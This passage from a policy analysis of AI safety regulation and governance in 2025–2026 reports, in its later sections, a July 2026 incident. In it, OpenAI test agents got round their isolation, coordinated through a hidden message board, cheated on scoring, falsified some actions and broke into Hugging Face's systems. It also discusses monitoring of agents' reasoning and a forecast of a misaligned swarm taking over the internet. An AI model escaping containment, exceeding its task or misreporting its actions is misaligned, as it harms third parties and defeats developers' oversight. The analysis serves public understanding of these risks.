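| Use inside the company | Same ban as for release, except for training and testing | Summary of catastrophic risks to the state, normally every three months |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but the plan must describe any use of outside assessors |
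| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees whose job is to manage the most serious risks |
| Data centres | Must identify customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model | None |
| Largest fine | 10% of training computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

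The most important change from SB 1047 to SB 53 is in who decides whether a developer's precautions are adequate. Under SB 1047, a court could have ruled that they were not. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law sets no standard for the explanation, as a later analysis for the California State Assembly noted, so a company with a weak plan can comply by following it.

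The law still does more than the voluntary commitments of 2023 did, because a company now acts illegally if it breaks its own published plan or makes a materially misleading statement about it. The $1 million fine is modest, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it.

Two articles in the San Francisco Public Press are more critical. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the loss of safety and liability provisions to industry lobbying. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed whom the law protects. An engineer who notices a danger while training a model, but has no formal responsibility for safety, may have to rely on older, more general whistleblower law. Narrowing the protections is hard to justify on grounds of evidence.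 Protecting more whistleblowers is an easy way to learn about risks, and even Lofgren had supported that part of SB 1047.

### New York and Illinois

Two other large states followed California's model. New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version much closer to SB 53 and signed it in December 2025. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

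New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, the same deadline that SB 1047 would have set. California allows 15 days. In practice, a company that operates in both states will have to meet the shorter deadline, at least where the two laws define an incident in the same way. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation.

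The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. Illinois is the first state to require one. SB 1047 would have started audits in 2026, so the veto and its aftermath delayed them by about two years.

It is unclear how much good an earlier start would have done, because few people are qualified to do the audits. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers are still learning what AI evaluators do and where their methods fall short. But requiring audits by law creates demand for auditors, so if states wait for the profession to mature first, there will be less demand to help it develop.

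### What the laws have revealed so far

Supporters defended SB 53 as a way to produce evidence, and its most useful result so far came from an outsider comparing a company's published plan with its conduct. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's plan called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, in case they deceived people or sabotaged safety research. The group said that the model had reached that level and that the safeguards appeared to be missing. OpenAI disputed the accusation. Whether or not the accusation was correct, the group could not have made it so precisely without a published plan to check against. Only the state's attorney general can take such a complaint to court.

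Incident reporting has done much worse. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. None of these events triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and the public learned of the break-in because OpenAI chose to reveal it. Hugging Face had itself detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to the tests, KQED reported.

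The gap comes from SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts even if no one is injured, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. SB 1047's definition was wider and covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under that definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in within 72 hours, though its lawyers could have argued about how much the risk had risen.

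*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener now says Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. He is right about the reporting rule, but it is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the break-in, because its ban on risky models exempted testing. Its general duties of care and cybersecurity rules covered testing, but nobody can say whether they would have led OpenAI to build a stronger test environment.

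An injury threshold is a strange choice for a law meant to supply early evidence. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because near misses are far more common than crashes and regulators can learn many of the same lessons from them. SB 53 excludes most near misses, so it partly recreated the problem Casper and his co-authors had described, in which companies decide what the public learns.

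Even the reports that companies must file are hard for outsiders to use, because they are exempt from California's public records law and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027, more than a year after the reporting law took effect. LaRoche (2026) also notes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require a company to report an incident but do not require it to investigate or specify what evidence it must keep. A report may therefore show that something went wrong without anyone being able to find out why.

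Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They call SB 53 a "critical first step" and think its main value will come from how the state carries it out, including how much detail it expects in safety plans and how it sorts incident reports. They also want the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Several of them helped write the 2025 expert report, so they are partly judging their own advice. However, they now describe dangers that were hypothetical a year earlier as "serious, documented concerns", citing models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases.

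The companies' positions have also changed. OpenAI, which had fought the state's regulation, now wants SB 53 made stricter, and Anthropic has called for binding tests. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that on 4 September Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois asked the companies to agree on a voluntary safety pact. Their states had just passed laws, which suggests they thought those laws could do little about the problem.

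Later that month Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, as LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes. On 18 November his administration published the resulting recommendations. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set minimum safety standards, require independent testing during training and after release, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It should also be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable ones. Parts of this go further than SB 1047, under which no official could order a shutdown without going to court.

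The administration justified the change by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. This was roughly the kind of evidence Newsom had asked for in 2024, and it arrived about when the bill's supporters had predicted. But the incidents were computer break-ins, and there is still no record of a model causing mass casualties. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, was one of the four experts who advised on the recommendations. In 2024 she had been among 17 authors who wanted strong evidence before highly committal policy, and she could hold without contradiction that the evidence had since become strong enough.

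The veto did not lead to a catastrophe in the next two years, and the delay helped the state understand better what to regulate. But most of that understanding came from accidents that companies chose to disclose, and very little came from the law that was meant to provide it. The recommendations still need legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

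## The Trump administration, from racing China to testing models

While California was rewriting its safety bill in 2025, the federal government was acting on a rival claim of urgency, that any delay in developing AI, even for safety, would let China take the lead.

President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, from the newsletter itbb, notes that this ended the order's reporting requirements for developers. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (full speech in The Spectator's *Read*). He also said that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action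 plan to ‘win AI race’* (2025).

In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, which contains more than 90 federal policies. The plan's opening lines, quoted in Asia Times, compare AI to the space race and call it "imperative" for America and its allies to win. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" in the White House announcement (2025).

The administration then turned to state laws such as California's. *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) describes a December 2025 order that threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal money if their AI rules went beyond a "minimally burdensome" national policy. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws. Congress had not done so by June, according to *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified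 Role Over Frontier Models* (SecureWorld, 2026). Illinois enacted its own safety law in July.

### A race with no finish date

The claim about China should be tested against the same four questions as warnings about safety. Its supporters said America had to act now, but they gave no date after which it would be too late. In the space race, President Kennedy had promised a Moon landing before the end of the 1960s, and anyone with a television could see who got there. Nobody has established what would count as winning the AI race.

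The evidence was also thin. The Action Plan opens by asserting that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. That is a reason to want the lead, but to show that a safety rule would lose it, the administration would have needed estimates of how far ahead American developers were, how much the rule would delay them and how fast China was catching up. In its best-known statements about the race, the administration asserted the danger without giving these figures.

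Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* quotes Vance as telling the Paris summit that the United States was already "the leader in AI". A short delay is less risky for a leader than for a country that is behind. But the same argument would have supported light regulation even more strongly if America had been trailing, so evidence about the state of the race hardly affected the conclusion.

The claim also relied on the assumption that rules would slow only one side. A security executive quoted by SecureWorld said China has required companies to file their generative AI services with its internet regulator since 2023.

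There are still grounds to fear losing the race to China. Amodei disagrees with the administration about regulation but thinks the stakes are even higher. In his June 2026 essay, he suggests that a country three years behind in powerful AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. This is a forecast, and he gives no evidence for the figure of three years. He concludes that democracies should deny China advanced chips, which could protect their lead without removing any safety rule. So people who agree about the race can still disagree about regulation at home.

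In May 2026 Trump said that America was still "leading everybody". His claim fits the theory that light regulation preserved the lead and the view that Biden's reporting requirements had never endangered it equally well.

### The model that Anthropic held back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not release to the public. Willison reported that the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). According to Anthropic, the model could also exploit "zero-day" flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed, and could combine several flaws into one sophisticated attack.

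Anthropic instead gave access to a group that included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, under the name Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) explains that these companies could use Mythos to test their own products for weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool.

In this urgency claim, Anthropic named both a harm and a measure. The harm would begin when attackers obtained a comparable model, and the lead time was the time software makers needed to repair their products. Anthropic could carry out the measure itself, without waiting for a law. It didn't say when attackers would catch up, but OpenAI soon gave selected users GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model with similar abilities, which suggests that the head start was short.

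The evidence was also better than that behind earlier warnings, because a company that receives a report of a flaw can reproduce the flaw without trusting Anthropic's description of the model. The general public could verify less for itself, since very few people could use Mythos.

The government reacted within weeks. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then head of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of financial firms. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. On 30 April, according to the law firm Jones Walker, the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, so officials who had described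 safety rules as a gift to China were now deciding which companies could use an American model.

### An order cancelled and then signed

The White House prepared an executive order on AI and cybersecurity and invited the heads of leading AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Trump told reporters that the order would get in the way of America's lead over China.

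Since the previous evening, Trump had spoken with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, an investor who had been the White House's AI "czar". Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". "Doomers" is a mocking term for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Sacks reportedly passed on a worry from the industry that a voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice.

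Trump signed a revised order in private on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR compared it with the draft in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found only two notable changes.

| | Draft for 21 May | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licensing | Not authorised | Not authorised |
| Government access before other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
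| Commerce Department's part | Agencies consult the head of its standards institute | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through the head of that institute |

CSIS confirms the change from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had asked for 14.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with securing the shorter window and keeping the framework voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory. It also reports that he and Ryan Baasch, an economic adviser, had pressed for the sentence against licensing. But the leaked draft already made the framework voluntary and included that sentence. If Sacks won those points, he did so before the cancellation, and the fight over the ceremony gained the industry little more than 60 days. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vance, concluded that Sacks had "lost the war" despite winning the battle over timing.

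Those 60 days could still matter in a close race. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones. A three-month review of every American release would cut the lead in released models to three months, while a one-month review would cut it to five. The lead would shrink further only if the reviews also slowed work on the next model. Trump's objection therefore depends on how large the lead is, which he didn't say, and on whether companies can continue their research while the government tests a finished model.

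A long review would also need more testers. Frazier and Rozenshtein cited a three-month period in which companies released six models. At that rate, officials would have an average of six models under review at once with a 90-day review, and two with a 30-day review. The two scholars supported the order but doubted that the government's testing centre could handle 90-day reviews.

### What the order does

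Most of the order is about the government's own defences. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening federal systems and to set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, through which government and industry would find software flaws and distribute fixes. These measures are useful whichever company or country builds another model like Mythos.

One section of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) covers testing. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government communications and intercepts foreign ones, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other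 trusted partners", and help choose those partners.

The 30-day period comes before the model goes to selected outside companies, such as the members of Glasswing, so the public may wait longer. Many summaries instead say the 30 days come before public release.

The section's final provision states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer who refuses to take part breaks no rule. Collin Hogue-Spears, the executive quoted by SecureWorld, argued that the president could hardly have gone further alone, because existing national-security laws give him no obvious power to make companies hand over models. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley wanted Congress to supply that power. Hawley had introduced a bill for compulsory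 federal testing in September 2025.

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a far shorter lead time than the EU's AI Act had. Officials did not publish the framework, so outsiders know it only through leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, but defines neither criterion clearly. Developers would have to keep a model in a high-security environment during the review and limit their own employees' access to it. That could slow research as well as sales, so the industry's complaint about lost time had some basis.

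The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. This leaves a large gap because some of the most advanced open models are Chinese. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. If a Chinese developer released an open model with Mythos's abilities, an American review would not delay it. Software makers would be safe only if they had already fixed the flaws in their products.

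### How much the demonstration explains

Years of warnings about future AI had not persuaded the Trump administration to review models, but within eight weeks of Anthropic announcing Mythos, it had issued an order for reviewing them. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release. But CSIS argues that Mythos had "done very little to change the overall approach", since most leading developers already had testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

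CSIS is right that the order barely changed the companies' habits, but it did change who does the testing. The NSA and the Treasury gained roles that might have been expected to go to a civilian testing body. The order doesn't mention CAISI, which had tested models since the Biden administration. According to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), officials had told the centre to take down an announcement of new agreements while the White House worked on the order.

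Agencies' interests can therefore explain who got which job. They don't explain the timing well, because the NSA and the Treasury had much the same interests in March as in May. Industry lobbying explains much of why the order was so mild, but it can't explain why an order appeared at all, since the best-documented lobbying was against it.

Public opinion is a stronger rival explanation. Most Americans wanted federal regulation of AI, and congressional elections were due in November. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies of the president's movement urged Trump to make testing mandatory. Still, the order dealt almost entirely with cybersecurity, and public concern about jobs and data centres would suggest a different focus.

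The order's narrow focus on cybersecurity is the best evidence that Mythos influenced it. AI companies had also warned about biological weapons and loss of control, but those warnings were forecasts rather than demonstrated abilities, and the order contains no test for either. Part of the reason may be that cybersecurity already had the backing of powerful agencies and frightened banks, and one case can't separate the effect of that backing from the effect of a demonstration. Mythos probably explains why the order came in the spring of 2026 and what it covered, while the industry's access to Trump explains most of the rest.

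Anthropic also had a commercial reason to advertise what its model could do. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that companies' incentive "to trumpet their capabilities" is "all the more reason" for the government to be able to test models itself.

### "Policy on the AI Exponential"

On 10 June, eight days after Trump signed the order, Amodei published the essay that called for going beyond transparency laws. He wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable" in the previous few months, and that the latest government actions were at least a year behind the technology. He proposed a law with five parts:

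- Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.
- The government could block or deter the release of a model that those tests showed to be unacceptably dangerous, with safeguards against political favouritism.
- The testers could be a government agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.
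- Developers would have to protect their models against theft and hire people to attack their defences.
- Developers would have to report serious incidents promptly.

By Amodei's own account, Mythos had proved only the cyber risk, so the argument for binding tests of the other three risks still depended on forecasts.

There is a good reason not to wait for a biological Mythos. When a model finds a flaw in a browser, the maker can repair it, so the demonstration helps defenders. Demonstrating that a model can help design a pathogen gives defenders no comparable fix. Amodei notes that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology and that the damage could be much greater. This argument supports testing early, but it doesn't show that a government should block releases on the basis of tests that nobody has yet validated.

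### A recall two days later

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control order covering Fable 5, the version of Mythos with strong safeguards that the company had just released to the public, and Mythos 5, the restricted version. The order required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use the models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the order unprecedented. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

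The bar on mandatory licensing, then ten days old, did not prevent this because it limits only the section of the order that contains it. Export-control law is a separate source of authority.

The evidence for such a drastic step seems to have been weak, though most of what is public comes from the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the letter gave no details. Officials had described a way to get around Fable's safeguards, and a demonstration revealed a few minor, known flaws. Other models on the market could find the same flaws, according to the company. By the end of June the government had let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, and it then agreed to lift the controls. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) noted that the NSA had been using Mythos and was among those affected.

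Three weeks after the president cancelled a voluntary review because it might slow American companies, his administration forced one of those companies to withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without a settled process, the first scare would bring "indiscriminate and panicked" rules. By June there was an order to create a process, but the process did not exist yet.

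Both sides of the argument over Amodei's essay can cite the episode. Opponents can point out that he asked for officials to have the power to block releases and within two days saw how they might use such a power. Anthropic replied that it still supported such a power if a statute made the process "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The newsletter article *Fable's Return and Fallout* doubted that governments should intervene at all but agreed that any intervention should follow a predictable process.

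### Capture, queues and China

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to Jones Walker. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he repeated the charge in August 2026, arguing that Anthropic wanted rules that only it could easily follow. Sacks compared Amodei's proposal to the DMV, the office where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in "long queues" for approval while China adopted no such constraints. Gavin Baker, another investor, blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI.

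Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, with exemptions based on revenue, training costs or a model's abilities. Such exemptions would help small firms but are less reassuring for a company just below the threshold, which would face its first compulsory tests just as it began to compete with Anthropic. He also thought people distrusted the industry mainly because it had not delivered the benefits it promised.

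Kahn sides mostly with Amodei. He points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite regulating them, and that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are stricter than American ones. The restaurant comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant doesn't require billions of dollars of computing. Sacks's warning about queues is harder to dismiss, because there are so few qualified testers that a legal duty to wait for them would give them great influence over the industry.

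The companies' proposals also lacked many practical details. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days before Amodei's essay. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the plan explained in far more detail how federal law would override state law than how risk would be measured or where the thresholds would lie. Amodei left such details to a separate legislative proposal. An answer to Sacks depends on them, because a narrow threshold and fast tests would mean short queues.

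### Cryptography: urgent but not imminent

In late 2026 AI companies warned about the encryption that protects bank transfers, messages and state secrets. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* had already described new attacks that researchers found with Mythos Preview, including one on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. None of the attacks affected a system in use.

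*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts that the later findings were more serious and reached the public in a confusing order. On 30 November Anthropic reported a theoretical attack on standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Independent cryptographers thought the attack impractical. On 2 December the NSA cited private disclosures from AI companies and called for immediately accelerating the move to post-quantum methods. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrencies plunged as investors tried to work out which message to believe.

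On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), saying that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current encryption while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the official American post-quantum standards and were not "an immediate threat to the public", but they urged everyone to change systems faster. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, drew attention to both the lack of an immediate threat and the call for faster change.

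Lead time is one reason the change can be urgent while the harm is distant. A maker can repair a flaw in one browser with an update, but replacing a method of encryption means changing every system that uses it. Secrets add a second delay. The NSA warned that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information" to read later, in a passage that Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes. A message sent today must stay secret for as long as its contents are sensitive, so the subtraction needs another term:

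latest safe start = date when an attack works − time to replace the system − years the data must stay secret

Suppose an attack becomes practical in December 2040 and a hospital must keep its records secret for ten years. If replacing its encryption takes three years, the hospital must begin by December 2027. If it can finish in six months, it can wait until June 2030. The attack is less urgent for a shop whose messages matter for only a day, which could wait until the late 2030s.

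Outsiders can't check the central evidence because the companies are keeping it secret. This seriously weakens a claim of urgency from businesses that profit from their models' reputation, but there is indirect support for it. Rival companies made the discoveries separately, and Tsai notes that British officials confirmed an undisclosed problem but saw no immediate threat. Anthropic and OpenAI are also moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, instead of several years from now. That work is expensive, and they would have little reason to rush it for publicity.

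The recommended measure was already sensible before these discoveries because of quantum computers. If the warning turns out to be exaggerated, most organisations will have done necessary work early. This time the companies used a version of the race argument in favour of a safety measure, pointing out that "American labs are not the only research labs".

The main risk in hurrying is that the new methods may have their own weaknesses, as the attack announced on 30 November suggests. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) therefore thinks that readiness depends more on being able to replace one algorithm with another quickly than on trusting any single one. This agility shortens the lead time, so an organisation that has it could respond to the next discovery with much less haste.

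## The 2026 agent incident, the call to slow down and the White House accord

In July 2026, while the White House was still working out its voluntary framework for testing models, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. An agent is a running copy of an AI model that uses a computer to carry out a task step by step on its own. Two months later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic used the break-in as central evidence in an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. By the end of September, six companies had signed a safety accord at the White House.

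### The test and the break-in

OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software to decide what safeguards they needed. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret code. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the instructions ruled out any other approach. The three researchers, from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident.

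ExploitGym's creators estimate that many of the exercises were impossible because in 30% to 40% of the programs nobody can use the specified flaw in the required way. The exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

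OpenAI had set up the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and left messages for one another on a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They assigned each other tasks, and some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own results but tell the others something useful. About 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face, which ended on 13 July. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out that month.

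Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were trying to steal the answers. But Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' messages and written reasoning, concluded that most of the agents already had their secret codes, which they had worked out by cheating. Some had read online that the scoring program would also check how an agent got its code, and they were looking for clues about how to fool the program. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

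Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part, and one of them called the attack "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly.

### Damage and missed warnings

The agents did little damage given how much access they had. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials but no sign of tampering with public models. According to a later Hugging Face timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, all apparently connected with the tests. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives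 us 7 bullets* (2026) reported that OpenAI also found its models had broken into four accounts on publicly available services.

The agents gained administrator-level control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers and, by 19 July, of a research cluster at OpenAI. With that control they could have done far more harm than they did.

OpenAI missed early signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet. In early July, heavy agent activity knocked out the shared service. The security team repaired it, accidentally erasing the messages, and restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the repair did not know about the message board. The company did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

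Schneier, a security expert, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread out of control and led to its author's conviction. A prosecutor would have trouble using the comparison, because the law's main offences require someone to access a computer intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have ordered the attack. Schneier also suggested that the same events would have caused an international crisis if the model had been Chinese.

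### What the break-in implies about stronger agents

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It is strong evidence that agents in 2026 could organise themselves, attack a company nobody had told them to attack, and continue for days before their developer noticed. Records from both companies and the outside investigation support this account.

Any claim about what a more capable group of agents would do is an inference. Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI not to examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances or how well the company's safeguards worked.

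Some of the details are reassuring. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that the agent sent every destructive command to the company's cloud systems as a simulation that would change nothing. OpenAI had also run the tests without the protections it gives customers. When it later repeated such tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. It also found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. These are OpenAI's own findings, though, and it had improved that system using what it learned from the incident.

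Most of the agents carried on after writing that they were exceeding their instructions. Agents had falsified actions in about 7% of the records that the outside investigators examined. All the cases they found were small experiments meant to fool the scoring program, but a developer that relies on such records to supervise its models has reason to worry about larger ones. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

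The lack of safeguards also makes the incident less unusual than it may seem, because companies test their newest models internally before anyone else uses them, and a test of dangerous abilities works best with some protections switched off. The Trump administration's 30-day review takes place shortly before release, so it would have come too late to catch this failure, and the main model involved was never going to be released.

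OpenAI responded with a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. In late August the company was still holding back its largest planned run of this kind. The halt was much shorter than the six months the 2023 pause letter requested, but no laboratory had paused then. This time OpenAI had specific repairs to make and could start them without waiting for its rivals.

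### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He argued that companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The argument has four premises, and the public evidence for them varies widely.

| Premise | Evidence offered | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Since about summer 2026, AI has advanced much faster because it does more of the work of building its successors | Pages published by OpenAI and Anthropic | The abilities of released models, but not how much of the research AI did |
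| Agents have acted together in attacks that nobody ordered | Reports on the Hugging Face incident and milder cases at other companies, including Anthropic | Most of the Hugging Face incident, which several organisations have documented |
| Within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that is more capable but equally misaligned could take over the entire internet | None beyond faster progress and the incident | Nothing yet |
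| Another year or two of safety research would greatly reduce the risk | Amodei's judgement that current models show researchers what can go wrong | Very little |

"Misaligned" means acting on goals the developer does not want. The takeover Amodei describes would use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, and could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The forecast period, counted from publication, runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

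This forecast turns a general concern into a claim that action is urgent, and it is the least supported part of the essay. Amodei worries about what a swarm "could be capable of" but gives no probability. He does not explain how the threat would grow from one company's servers to the whole internet, which is a very large step. Defenders will have better models too. The forecast also assumes that agents will be as misaligned in 2027 as they were in July 2026, although the incident has prompted OpenAI to train its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions. It is hard to know how well this training will work, because more capable agents may also be better at hiding what they do.

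Slowing down could make sense even if the forecast is unlikely to come true. If the damage would be $200 billion, a 5% chance of it is an expected loss of $10 billion, which could justify a fairly expensive delay. But the delay would have to make the harm less likely, or at least postpone it. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Slowing the leading American companies would not stop someone else from running such a model carelessly.

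Amodei's plan has three parts:

- Every company developing frontier models would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would check its safety practices, report incidents and assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.
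- The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

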